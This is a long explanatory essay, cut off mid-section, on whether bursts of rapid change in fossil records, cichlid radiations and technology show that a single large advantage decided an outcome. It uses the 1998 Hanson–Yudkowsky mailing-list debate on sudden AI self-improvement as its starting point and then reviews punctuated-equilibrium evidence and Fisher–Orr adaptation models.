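# Do Bursts of Rapid Change in Evolution and Technology Show That One Large Advantage Decided the Outcome?

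## What is claimed when a burst is read as proof of one big advantage?

Life and technology have both gone through long periods of little change and short periods of great change. A *burst* is a period in which, at a stated time scale, change is much faster than in the periods before and after it. *Stasis* is a long period with little or no net change in the form of a species or in the best performance of a technology. Some writers infer from a burst that one large advantage, such as a mutation or an invention, caused it, and that whoever held this advantage prevailed. Others reply that many small steps, outside events, feedback or chance can produce the same pattern, so a burst alone does not show what caused it.

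Lake Victoria, in East Africa, dried out during the last ice age and began to refill about 17,000 years ago. *A continuous fish fossil record reveals key insights into adaptive radiation* (Ngoepe, Muschick and colleagues, 2023) reports that one lineage of fish, the haplochromine cichlids, has since split into roughly 500 species that live nowhere else. Catfish, carp-like fish and another group of cichlids colonised the young lake at the same time, but none of them diversified on anything like this scale. The number of species cannot show whether the haplochromines diversified so much because of one superior trait, though anyone who knew only the outcome might suppose so.

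### The exchange of September 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed this inference unusually thoroughly in September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in the far future of technology. They were debating what would happen once machines surpassed human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had drafted a design for a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code and uses the added intelligence to improve it further, and he expected such a program to advance in sudden leaps. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that it would.

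On 8 September, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked what this expectation could be based on other than earlier cases in which intelligence had grown. He thought those cases were evidence against it. Creatures try the easy improvements first, which offsets the benefit of being smarter, and whole economies improve together rather than one creature improving itself. Most importantly, "big wins", the debaters' term for single mutations or ideas that supply a large share of the total improvement, are rare. He argued that growth comes mainly from many small improvements accumulating.

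In his reply, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted Hanson's account of human genetic evolution, but only for the past 50,000 years. He wrote that punctuated equilibrium seemed to be the rule on any larger scale. The term comes from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, whose theory holds that species change little for most of their existence and that most change happens when new species split off. Yudkowsky used it more loosely, to mean "slow stability for eons, then a sudden leap". His example was the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Ice Age Europe, which he called a very sharp event. He described a pattern of "breakthroughs and bottlenecks", in which a fundamental breakthrough opens the way to a series of big wins, followed by slow optimization until the next breakthrough.

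Yudkowsky did not base his whole forecast on this history. He said in the same post that he was reasoning from his own design and that analogies were out of place. But he cited the fossils and the Cro-Magnons to answer Hanson's charge that sudden leaps run contrary to experience.

Two days later, in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson replied that such breakthroughs took a "short" time only compared with a million years. He added that they seemed to be breakthroughs in how fast things could grow rather than in how much of anything there was. The number of Cro-Magnons, for instance, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

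A made-up example shows the difference between a level and a growth rate. Villages A and B have 1,000 people each, and both grow by 1% a year. A thousand newcomers then move to village A at once, which raises its level but leaves its growth rate at 1%. Village B gets no newcomers, but its growth rate rises to 3% a year. After ten years, A has about 2,210 people and B about 1,340. B overtakes A after some 35 years, and after 50 years it leads by about 4,380 to 3,290. A record with one entry every thousand years would show a sudden rise in both villages. But the two cases differ a good deal in how they affect who prevails, because A's neighbours face a rival that doubled overnight, while B's neighbours have a generation in which to copy whatever is driving its growth. Hanson (2000) later modelled the whole history of world output as a sequence of such growth rates.

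Yudkowsky did not think the point applied to his argument. He replied that evening that evolution had sharply raised the smartness of early humans. The growth rate of culture or population may have risen afterwards, he argued, but smartness itself had jumped in level. This position is coherent, and both men could be right about different quantities. Its weakness is that neither of them had a measurement of smartness over time. Yudkowsky inferred the jump from the growth that followed it, and the two men were disputing whether that inference was justified.

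He also argued that anyone who looks at too short a stretch of a punctuated history will miss the big wins. He wrote that there have been none in human evolution since the Cro-Magnons and none in social life since agriculture and cities. The warning is sound, but a coarse time scale also misleads, because it makes any quick run of small steps look like one leap.

Hanson had proposed a test. If half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, one could write them on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good a programmer as anybody else. That is plainly false, and he took this as a sign that many small insights matter. Yudkowsky countered that the central idea of general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. He regarded the theory as one very complex big insight within a structure of large, medium and small ones. The reply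 weakens the test somewhat because it leaves no agreed way to count insights, so two people can see the same body of work as one step or several hundred.

Yudkowsky had also cited a press release about H. Allen Orr's mathematical theory of adaptation, in which a population adapts through a few large mutations and many more small ones. Hanson read the paper itself and, on 23 September, opened a new thread, *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*. He pointed out that Orr assumes the best form for the population shifts suddenly and then stays the same. Because the model assumes sudden change, it cannot be evidence that change is sudden.

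Yudkowsky answered that the geological evidence had already established the pattern and that Orr was explaining it. He listed three possible explanations. Large environmental shifts may strengthen selection. Adaptation may mix large and small mutations, as in Orr's theory. Or small mutations may circulate in a population until two that work well together happen to meet and spread. He thought all three describe real phenomena. The fossil pattern, he wrote, "neither requires nor prohibits single big-win mutations", and it might not even bear on the path of a seed AI. He therefore no longer inferred a single large cause from the burst, but he kept the forecast, partly on the separate ground that a self-improving program has positive feedback.

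Hanson accepted the concession and added that the first few adaptations can be very big wins if the environment changes extremely fast. But if the rate of change only varies by a factor of a hundred, he argued, the result is a mixture of small and "itsy-bitsy" wins, with no big ones.

Curt Adams, another member of the list, defended Orr. He argued that the theory predicts bursts when a population meets a new situation, and that genetic studies of the differences between species are consistent with it. Hanson asked how widely the rates of change vary. If they vary only by a factor of ten, he said, then punctuated equilibrium is true in some sense, but so is the view that small changes dominate. Variation by ten orders of magnitude would be different. Adams narrowed his claim to the origin of species, where he said a few important genes explain most of the differences. On 25 September Hanson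 said again that settling the dispute required knowing how concentrated in time biological innovation was, and "over how many orders of magnitude" the effects of genes followed Orr's pattern.

The same day Adams, who had been defending punctuated equilibrium, said that it was a poor model for Yudkowsky's purpose because change can be fast while ability rises slowly. The African lakes may produce many new fish species, he wrote, but "they're all still just fish". Hanson granted that the important genetic changes might cluster where species split, but he doubted that most innovation happened there. A large species may collect useful variants over a long time, and small new groups may then try them in combination, so the burst releases potential that built up earlier.

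In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) estimate that 99% of the change in body form among cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, coincided with the splitting of species. This estimate describes when form changed, but not how many steps each split involved. As Adams had said, a change of form also need not be a gain in ability.

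### Four claims in one inference

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Adams were at times disputing different things. To get from a burst to a decisive advantage, meaning one advantage large enough to settle by itself who prevails, one has to hold all of the following:

1. Change was concentrated in time.
2. One step supplied most of it.
3. The holder of that step prevailed because of it.
4. The lead lasted.

To show that change was concentrated in time, an investigator needs a dated series and a time scale fixed beforehand. Cichlids provide good evidence of this kind. *Ancient hybridization fuels rapid cichlid fish adaptive radiations* describes a regional group of 700 species that began to diversify 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, of which at least 500 arose in Lake Victoria within the past 15,000 years. The dates are less certain than they look, however. *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure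 of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* puts the average split between the lake species it examines at about 19,000 years ago, somewhat before the lake refilled, and notes that such estimates are sensitive to which species are chosen and how the data are filtered.

To show that one step supplied most of the change, an investigator has to break the total down into its steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) point out in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* that we cannot tell from a long-run growth rate whether the change came through repeated small gains or a similar total packed into a short interval. Suppose a machine becomes ten times as good over a century. Its average growth is 2.3% a year whether it improved in one tenfold leap or in 24 successive steps of about 10% each. A rapid gain is not proof of a single leap either, since all 24 improvements could fall within five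 years. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr making the corresponding point about evolution, that whether change is gradual and how fast it goes are independent questions.

Hanson's question about orders of magnitude is relevant here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a process has 100 steps whose effects add up, and 99 of them have size 1. If the remaining step has size 10, it supplies 9% of the total. If it has size 1,000, it supplies 91%. But if there are 9,999 steps of size 1 instead of 99, the step of size 1,000 supplies only 9%. Judging how much the largest step contributed therefore requires knowing the number of small steps as well as the range of sizes, and small steps are the easiest for investigators to miss.

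The claim that the holder prevailed because of the step is a claim about cause, so testing it requires a comparison with rivals. Ngoepe and colleagues made such a comparison for Lake Victoria. They identified 7,623 fossil fish teeth and other tooth remains from four sediment cores, most of them to a particular group, and so could follow the competitors from the beginning. The haplochromines were not the first fish to arrive or the most numerous at the start. But when deep, open water formed between 13,000 and 12,000 years ago, the carp-like fish and the catfish vanished from the deepening sites while the haplochromines stayed. The haplochromines' advantage was an unusual ability to live in many habitats. The other cichlid group, the oreochromines, had much of this ability too but did not split into hundreds of species. Ngoepe and colleagues therefore suggest that a new habitat, a versatile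 fish, and a large stock of genetic variation had to coincide. The haplochromines had inherited that variation from a crossing of two lineages before the modern lake existed, which is close to what Hanson had guessed about potential that builds up first and shows later. One lake cannot prove that the combination is necessary, but it does show how an important advantage can fall short of being decisive.

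We can tell whether a lead lasted only from the later record, not from the date of the burst. The carp-like fish dominated the young Lake Victoria for several thousand years, and an observer judging the outcome during that time would have named the wrong winner.

All four claims also have to be true. If each had a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be about 0.41.

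### How far a burst should move an estimate

A burst is evidence for a single large advantage only to the extent that bursts are rarer without one. Several rival explanations bear on how rare they are:

- *Faster small steps.* Conditions may change more quickly for a while, and many minor adaptations or improvements then follow in close succession.
- *Outside shocks.* An asteroid, an eruption or a shift of climate may remove the incumbents or open new ground, and *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems (2012)* notes that one cannot tell in advance whether a large event had an outside cause, an internal one or both.
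- *Chains of effects.* In the systems that *Self-Organized Criticality and Punctuated Equilibria* describes, a change in one species alters the conditions for others, and a small impact can set off an enormous response.
- *Waiting.* Bakhtin, Katsnelson and Wolf (2020), in *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations*, show that in a simple model a large population spends most of its time in stasis and moves quickly when a new beneficial mutation spreads, without any special conditions.
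- *Thresholds in adoption.* Small technical improvements can produce an abrupt change in use where people resist switching and each user's choice affects the others, a result that M'Hamdi and Jeong take from an earlier model by Loch and Huberman.
- *Stored potential.* Variation or knowledge may accumulate unseen until some event allows it to show.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Before looking at the record, someone gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that a single large advantage decided a certain outcome. Under that hypothesis a burst would appear with probability 0.9. Under all the rival explanations taken together it would appear with probability 0.6. The record does contain a burst. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability is

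(0.20 × 0.9) / (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

The burst has counted in favour of the single advantage, but the hypothesis remains much less likely than not. If bursts appear equally often with or without a single advantage, the probability stays at 0.20. It would rise to one half if bursts appeared in only 22.5% of the cases without a single advantage. At 5% it would rise to about 0.82, and the inference would be a good one. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often the rival explanations produce bursts. That is a question about fossils, genes and price series, and examining the burst itself more closely cannot answer it.

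The way people choose examples is also a problem. If someone searches history for bursts and then asks what caused them, every case on the list will contain a burst, whatever its cause. The probability of finding a burst is then one whether or not a single large advantage decided the outcome, so finding one does not change the estimate.

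## What does punctuated equilibrium say, and does the fossil record support it?

Yudkowsky was drawing on a theory about fossil species when he wrote that geological evidence had established a pattern of long stability and sudden leaps. Palaeontologists had long expected one species to turn into the next through a series of slightly different forms. They seldom found such a series in successive layers of rock, and they usually blamed gaps in the layers. In 1972 Eldredge and Gould offered another explanation: the fossils should change abruptly even where the layers have no gaps.

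### From a small population to a sudden fossil

The 1972 paper relied on Ernst Mayr's account of how species form in geographical isolation. The argument has five steps:

1. A widespread species changes little. Its populations interbreed, and this mixing averages out whatever each of them gains by adapting to local conditions.
2. A small population at the edge of the range loses contact with the rest.
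3. Selection is strong there, no genes flow in from outside, and the population changes fast. In time its members can no longer breed with the parent species, so a new species exists.
4. The new species spreads, sometimes into the parent's territory.
5. It is now widespread itself, and it changes little until it dies out.

A collector at one site therefore finds the old form in layer after layer and then the new one, with nothing in between. The intermediate animals were few, existed only briefly and probably lived elsewhere. The new form's sudden appearance may only be the arrival of a species that evolved somewhere else.

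In 1977 Gould and Eldredge stressed that punctuated equilibrium was a claim about frequency, so a few good cases of gradual change or stasis would not settle whether it was right.

By 1993 Gould and Eldredge had changed their view of why evolutionary change should happen when species split. Mayr had supposed that isolation in a small population sets off a "genetic revolution", but later research did not support this. Gould and Eldredge instead adopted a 1987 suggestion by the biologist Douglas Futuyma. He argued that local populations adapt all the time, but interbreeding or local extinction soon erases the result, whereas a population that no longer interbreeds with its relatives keeps its changes. If he is right, splitting preserves change without causing it, and a burst in the fossil record shows when an adaptation became permanent but little about how large or unusual it was.

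### How slow a burst can be

Supporters of the theory usually allow 50,000 to 100,000 years for a transition. For a species that lasts five million years, the lower figure is 1% of its existence. If the rock holds one layer of fossils for every 100,000 years, collectors have a 50% chance of missing a 50,000-year transition entirely, even if they dig where it happened.

Suppose the animals breed once a year and their shells grow from 50 to 60 millimetres during those 50,000 years. That 20% increase averages about 0.0004%, or 0.0002 millimetres, per generation, which is too little for anyone living among the animals to notice. At 1% per generation, the same change would take 19 generations. The steps in this second history are more than 2,000 times larger, but both histories look the same in layers 100,000 years apart, so a geological burst can consist of very small steps.

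Punctuated equilibrium does not require giant mutations, though Gould was partly responsible for the impression that it does. In *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis*, the evolutionary geneticist Jerry Coyne (2021) quotes a 1980 passage in which Gould imagined the gill-arch bones of a jawless fish moving forward in one step to form the first jaws. When critics objected, Eldredge and Gould replied that they had never meant their theory to be about sudden leaps by mutation. Fossils could not settle whether such leaps occur, because the size of single mutations is a question for genetics.

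Fast change can also occur in a lineage that does not split. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, treats punctuated equilibrium and the older gradualism as two cells in a matrix of possible models, in which a lineage may change slowly or abruptly, with or without branching.

*Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia* (Bicknell, Collins and colleagues, 2018) describes what seems to be an abrupt change without branching. The researchers measured 1,459 shells of a single-celled sea organism from one deep-sea drilling site, dating from 5.9 to 4.5 million years ago. Between 5.2 and 5.1 million years ago, the shells became more inflated and the range of variation among them fell by about half. The researchers compared nine models of how the main measure of shape changed. A random walk followed by stasis received 92% of the statistical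 support, and a steady trend received about 1%. They found no sign of two distinct forms living side by side. But the change occurs just where the samples switch from one drill hole to another a few metres away, and just after an interval that yielded no normal specimens. The researchers think migration is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Is stasis the rule?

For two decades palaeontologists disagreed about whether their case studies supported punctuated equilibrium. Some reviewers concluded that it was dominant, others that it was rare or that the evidence was mixed, even though they covered much the same studies. They were counting verbal judgements and had no agreed way to decide between conflicting ones.

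Gene Hunt's *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* replaced the verdicts with a comparison of statistical models. The method treats a fossil series as a sequence of steps and compares three models. Under directional change, the average step differs from zero, so the trait tends to move one way. In an unbiased random walk, the average step is zero, but the steps accumulate, so the trait may end up far from its starting value. Under stasis, the trait values scatter around a fixed mean, and changes don't accumulate. The method scores each model on how well it fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each adjustable parameter.

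If steps have mean μ and variance σ², then after T steps the expected change is μT and the random spread around it is σ√T. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the expected change and the spread are both 10 after 100 steps, so the trend is hard to see. After 10,000 steps, the expected change is 1,000 and the spread is 100, so the trend is obvious. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), a study of explanations of human evolution, also makes the point that a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise at a fine time scale and like a trend at a coarse one.

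Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied the method to 251 series from 53 lineages, each series with 6 to 114 samples. Most of the series came from molluscs, mammals and microscopic shelled organisms. Directional change best explained only 5% of the series. Two larger surveys with partly overlapping data followed. Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015), in *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis*, used 709 series and also tried models with sudden shifts or changes of mode partway through. The palaeontologist Kjetil Voje analysed 450 series in 2016.

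| Survey | Series | Stasis throughout | Directional change | Random walk or a more complex model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 2007 | 251 | 46% | 5% | 49% |
| Hunt and colleagues, 2015 | 709 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| Voje, 2016 | 450 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

Stasis is thus roughly three to nine times as common as sustained directional change. Hunt concluded in 2007 that the rarity of directional evolution corroborated a key claim of the theory. But in each survey, stasis throughout best describes fewer than half the series. Including series that were static for only part of their length raises the share in the 2015 survey to 63%. *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, a defence of the theory, cites both of the later surveys among the studies that uphold stasis. That is fair if the alternative is steady gradual change, but less fair if "dominant" means "in most cases", and much of the remaining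 disagreement is over that word.

The large share of random walks matters more for whether bursts show that one large advantage decided the outcome. Eldredge and Gould contrasted stasis with steady change, but many fossil species fit neither pattern. A species whose traits follow a random walk may end up looking very different from its ancestor without a trend or a burst.

Several features of the surveys limit what their percentages can show. Stasis is less likely to be the best-fitting model when a series covers more time, so the result depends partly on the length of the period sampled. Nearly half of the static series in the 2015 survey are consistent with no real evolutionary change, since sampling error alone could explain the fluctuations. In the others, the trait changed a good deal but kept returning to similar values. The surveys also examine one trait at a time, so they may miss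 a change in shape if they measure only size. Gould argued that collectors prefer to publish interesting trends, which would make directional change look more common than it is.

Selection can continue during stasis. Hunt and colleagues simulated a trait that followed a long temperature record, and this simple model reproduced important aspects of the fossil results, including frequent stasis. When conditions fluctuate within limits, a population that follows them closely will show little net change over a million years.

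Temperature cannot be the full explanation, though. In Skepticblog's *Happy Darwin Day* (2012), a palaeontologist recounts his study of a whole regional fauna of fossil mammals in western North America, many of them with dozens of specimens at each level. Nearly every lineage was static, apart from one small hoofed mammal that gradually became smaller. Even the cooling at the end of the Eocene, which he describes as the largest climate change of the past 50 million years, produced no burst of change, perhaps because species move with their preferred habitat or because their teeth and bones depend little on temperature.

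### Does change cluster where species split?

Palaeontologists have done much less to test the theory's other half, the link between change and the formation of new species. To test it, they have to follow several species through time, work out which descended from which, and compare the change within species with the change between them.

Alan Cheetham and his colleagues tested punctuated equilibrium from the 1980s onwards in *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans, which are tiny sea animals that live in colonies. They found small fluctuations within species and much larger differences between them, and many palaeontologists came to regard the study as the best test the theory had passed. In 2020 Voje and colleagues reanalysed the material and found that the bursts of change when species split depended on how one handles missing data and whether one combines measured traits with traits sorted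 into classes.

In 2013 Hunt studied *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of small deep-sea crustaceans, using 51 populations from 14 species-level lineages. His model included a pulse of change at every split, in addition to any change within species. The pulses seemed to account for nearly all the change along the main axis of variation in shape, almost none along the next axis, and about half the change in body size. But for every trait except the main axis, the margin of error ran from near zero to nearly 100%. So even with an unusually good set of fossils, the question remained open for most traits.

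These wide margins call for caution about the cephalopod estimate by Douglas and colleagues, which places nearly all change at the times when lineages split. When a family tree lacks long series of dated ancestors, researchers who use it must make strong assumptions about how much change occurred within species. The estimate is important, but it covers only one group, and a fossil test like Hunt's would be a valuable check on it.

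The reasoning can also be circular. Palaeontologists usually recognise fossil species by their form. If a single lineage changes quickly, they may give the later form a new name, and the change then counts as the origin of a species by definition. One way to avoid this is to look for fossils of the ancestor that date from after the descendant appeared. If both forms were alive at the same time, the lineage did split.

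### Can small steps account for the large jumps?

Large differences do accumulate over longer spans than most fossil series cover. In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda and colleagues (2011) combined measurements of body size from living populations, fossils and comparisons between species. Over spans of up to about a million years, body size often changed fast but tended to stay within bounds. Over longer spans, differences grew with time, and the best-fitting model combined bounded fluctuations with rare, large bursts. De Lisle and colleagues read studies of this kind as showing rapid change for a handful of generations, then long relative stability, though they note that the lineages we can observe may be the ones that happened to have stable conditions.

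A burst in such a model is a statistical quantity, and a pulse that looks instantaneous over tens of millions of years may have lasted for thousands of generations. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, ask whether large changes need a special explanation. They placed the body sizes of 2,859 mammal species on a family tree. Their model, which has no mechanism for jumps, can shift the average size along a branch and can separately change how widely an ancestor's descendants vary in size.

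The best version of the model contained 417 directional changes and 119 changes in variability. The directional changes averaged about fivefold. The greatest increase, nearly a hundredfold over 7.6 million years, occurred on the branch leading to the baleen whales. The greatest decrease, more than a hundredfold over 2.25 million years, led to the elephant shrews. Pagel and colleagues explain such shifts as biased random walks, in which ordinary small steps happen to go mostly one way.

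If the ancestors of elephant shrews bred once a year, a reduction of that size needs an average change of only about 0.0002% a generation. This average does not prove that the animals shrank in tiny steps, because the tree does not show when the change happened along the branch, and most of it could have happened in a short period. But the study shows that small steps are sufficient, so a large change is not by itself evidence of large steps.

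Another of its results bears on Yudkowsky's idea that one breakthrough opens the way to further wins. If mammal size had evolved that way, large shifts in size should have come with greater variation among the descendants. Pagel and colleagues found that the two kinds of change occurred on the same branch more often than chance would predict in only 8 of 119 possible cases, and in two of those 8, variation decreased. The expected link is nearly absent, though the comparison is loose because body size is a poor stand-in for ability.

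### How rock can create a burst

Geologists estimate that a typical section of rock preserves between 3% and 30% of the time it spans. Palaeontologists must convert the height of a fossil in the section into an age, and many assume that sediment built up at a constant rate. In an invented example, a shell lengthens by one millimetre every 100,000 years, and ten metres of sediment normally build up in that time. During one period of 100,000 years, only one metre forms. Anyone who assumes a constant rate will read that metre as 10,000 years and conclude that the shell evolved ten times faster than usual.

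Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann made a well-known claim that a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, evolved quickly for 600,000 years. They suggested that such "punctuated gradualism" might be common. MacLeod later revised the dating and found that the fast interval coincided with unusually thin rock. With the new dates, the burst disappeared. But when Hunt (2008) fitted formal models to the lineage in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, the best one had two periods of stasis with faster but not directional change between them. Analyses of even this intensively studied lineage have therefore disagreed about whether its evolution was punctuated or gradual.

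Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, investigated the problem with simulations, in which they knew the true history. They modelled two limestone platforms of the kind that forms in warm, shallow seas. In one, sea level rose and fell mainly in million-year cycles, while in the other it followed the actual, faster changes of the past 2.58 million years. They let lineages evolve by stasis, an unbiased random walk or a steady trend, and then sampled the simulated rock at every metre.

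Long gaps in the sediment made steady trends look like jumps, because lineages kept changing while no sediment formed and the next layer showed all the accumulated change at once. Stasis looked the same with or without gaps. How the missing time was divided mattered more than its total. Two sites whose completeness differed by only two percentage points preserved the same lineages very differently, because one had a few long gaps and the other had many short ones.

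The statistical tests were more reliable than visual inspection. They usually identified stasis and steady trends correctly, and gaps had only a weak effect on them. They did less well with random walks. At one location, they favored a trend in 18% of runs even though a random walk had produced the data, and taking more samples did not help. These results are somewhat reassuring about the surveys, but the study had two limits. It compared only three models, none of which included a jump, so it could not show whether the tests would mistake a gap for a burst. The simulated rock was also about half complete, far more than is usually estimated for real rock. Hohmann and colleagues suggest checking whether jumps coincide with gaps or thin layers, as false jumps should but real ones need not.

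Noise can also produce false stasis. In earlier simulations by Hannisdal, small samples made every mode of evolution look static. Hohmann and colleagues did not find this effect, but they used 100 specimens per sample, more than most collectors can obtain. If both biases are at work, a poor record will tend to resemble punctuated equilibrium however the lineage evolved, because gaps exaggerate the bursts and small samples hide change between them.

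Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, criticises the model-fitting itself. He simulated trends with realistic measurement errors, took ten samples from each and tried to recover the average step and the variance of the steps. Over many runs, the method estimated the average step well but not the variance. In 397 of 1,000 runs with regular sampling, and in 439 with irregular sampling, the estimated variance was below zero, which is impossible. The user must then set it to zero, which reduces the random walk to a straight line with sampling error around it. In single runs, the estimated slope could be 50% too high or too low compared with the slope from generalised least squares, a standard regression method. Four real cases, from a bryozoan, two ostracods and a stickleback, also gave negative variances.

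The criticism mainly weakens estimates of how fast a trait was changing. It does not overturn the survey counts, because these come from ranking models and do not depend on an exact slope. But the unbiased random walk uses the same step variance, and Ergon notes that the problem remains when the average step is zero. The exact split between random walks and the other categories is therefore less reliable. The rarity of long, steady trends is a safer finding, since a strong trend is the easiest of the patterns to detect.

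### The quarrel over mechanism

Coyne accepts that the fossils may show a jerky pattern, but he objects to the processes that Eldredge and Gould proposed to explain it, which he calls "definitively falsified". He sees no need for a new mechanism to explain an uneven pace, because ordinary evolutionary theory already predicts rapid change under strong selection and little change under weak selection. Darwin himself thought that species probably spend more time unaltered than changing.

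Coyne criticises several parts of the proposed mechanism. Eldredge and Gould argued that a species stays the same because its development constrains it or because interbreeding cancels local change, and they played down the usual explanation, selection in favour of the average form. They thought a small isolated population could escape these limits through random changes in its genes. Experimenters have repeatedly reduced populations to very small numbers, sometimes to two individuals, but Coyne says they have never seen this produce even the beginning of a barrier to interbreeding. He adds that competition among whole species, to which Gould gave a large role, is far too slow to build something as complex as a jaw. Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin had made much of this case in 1982, and Hancock and colleagues updated it in 2021.

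Defenders of punctuated equilibrium have largely abandoned its original mechanism. Gould came to think that stasis, the long periods in which species change little, might be the theory's most important contribution. Populations alive today often evolve quickly and carry plenty of genetic variation, so before 1972 few biologists expected species to show so little net change over a million years. Biologists now call this the paradox of stasis and still argue over its cause. Pointing to stasis is a good defense of that part of the theory, but inferring a large advantage from a burst requires a theory of the bursts, and that is the part defenders have conceded most.

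### Which of the four claims do fossils test?

Fossil series mainly test the claim about timing, which is one of the four claims that lead from a burst to a decisive advantage. Many lineages did change little for long periods, and some changed abruptly between them, but stasis broken by bursts is only one of several common patterns. Fossils usually cannot show whether one step produced most of a change. Palaeontologists know of one series detailed enough to follow a population as it adapts to new conditions. It comes from a lake bed with yearly layers, in which a stickleback population gradually loses its armour. Even these fossils show only the population's average form, not how many mutations were involved.

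The survey data are even less informative about which species prevailed, because each series follows a trait within one lineage and contains no rivals. Coyne points out that the 1972 theory also never explained why a new species should replace the old one when it returns from isolation. A burst followed by long stasis shows that a new form lasted, but it may have shared the sea floor with its parent species. The best evidence that a lineage split is that the ancestor was still alive after the descendant appeared, so the clearest examples of punctuated equilibrium are cases in which the new species had not displaced the old one, at least at first.

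## How many steps make up one burst of adaptation?

Researchers can use fossils to date a burst of change, but not to count the mutations in it. Geneticists have studied the number of mutations using mathematical models, microbes evolving in the laboratory, and crosses between living varieties.

### From Fisher to Orr

The mathematics began in 1930 with Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics. He compared an organism to a microscope slightly out of focus. A large random turn of the knob will almost certainly make the picture worse, while a tiny turn has nearly an even chance of improving it.

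Fisher's geometric model makes this exact. Each trait is one dimension of a space, the organism is a point in that space, and the form best suited to the environment is another point, the optimum. A mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum. Suppose there are *n* traits, the organism is at distance *z* from the optimum, and the mutation has size *r*. When *n* is large, the probability that the mutation helps is

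P = 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / (2z),

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 25 traits and a distance of 1, a mutation of size 0.1 has a 40% chance of helping. At size 0.4 the chance is 16%, and at size 0.8 it is 2%. With 100 traits, even a mutation of size 0.4 has only a 2% chance, because a complex organism can go wrong in more ways. Fisher concluded that adaptation is made of very small mutations.

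Half a century later, Motoo Kimura found a gap in this argument, as Orr (1999) recounts in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*. Chance eliminates most of the helpful mutations while only a few individuals carry them. A mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, so one with a 1% advantage vanishes about 98 times out of 100. Larger helpful mutations bring larger advantages, so they survive more often. In the example with 25 traits, suppose that the advantage is proportional to the size of the mutation and that all sizes arise equally often. A mutation of size 0.3 is then about 1.7 times as likely to help and spread as one of size 0.1, and nearly four times as likely as one of size 0.8. Kimura therefore expected mutations of intermediate size to contribute most to adaptation.

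Both men had considered a single step, but Orr considered the whole adaptive walk, the series of beneficial mutations by which a population approaches the optimum. Each step shortens the remaining distance, so the population faces the same problem on a smaller scale and its next step is smaller on average. In 1998, in the work that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about, Orr combined the steps from many walks. He found that the sizes of the fixed mutations (those that had spread to every member of the population) followed a roughly exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common and large ones become rapidly rarer. About 37% of steps exceed the average size, 5% exceed three times the average, and 0.7% exceed five times.

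Orr's 1999 simulations showed that this result does not depend much on the details. It holds if small mutations arise more often than large ones and the average mutation is small compared with the starting distance. It also holds approximately when one measures a single trait, as geneticists usually must.

### How much does the largest step supply?

An exponential distribution does not by itself say how much of the total the largest step supplies, because that also depends on the number of steps. Suppose that a walk has *k* steps, that their sizes are independent draws from one exponential distribution, and that they simply add up. The largest step then supplies on average

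(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k) / k

of the total.

| Steps in the walk | Average share of the largest step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 5% |

This simplifies Orr's model, in which later steps tend to be smaller than earlier ones and do not all point straight at the optimum. But it helps with the question Hanson kept asking in 1998, which was how many orders of magnitude the effects span. Among 100 steps with exponentially distributed sizes, the largest is on average about 500 times the size of the smallest, but only about five times the size of the average step. Most of the range comes from very small steps, so effects can vary widely without any step mattering very much.

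In one set of simulations in Orr's 1999 paper, with 25 traits, 1,000 populations took about 32,000 steps in total to cover 90% of the distance, or about 32 each. The paper gives no percentage for the first or the largest step, but the formula above would give the largest of 32 steps about 13% of the total.

A different model, from Orr's *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* (2002), gives a much higher figure. It replaces Fisher's space of traits with DNA sequences. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, since each letter can change into three others. Selection can normally reach only these neighbours, because two particular mutations would take too long to turn up together. Before the environment changes, the current sequence is better than all its neighbours. Afterwards it may be only the 50th best. One of the 49 better sequences then takes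 over, and each one's chance of doing so is proportional to its advantage. The new sequence has 3,000 neighbours of its own, and the process repeats until no neighbour is better.

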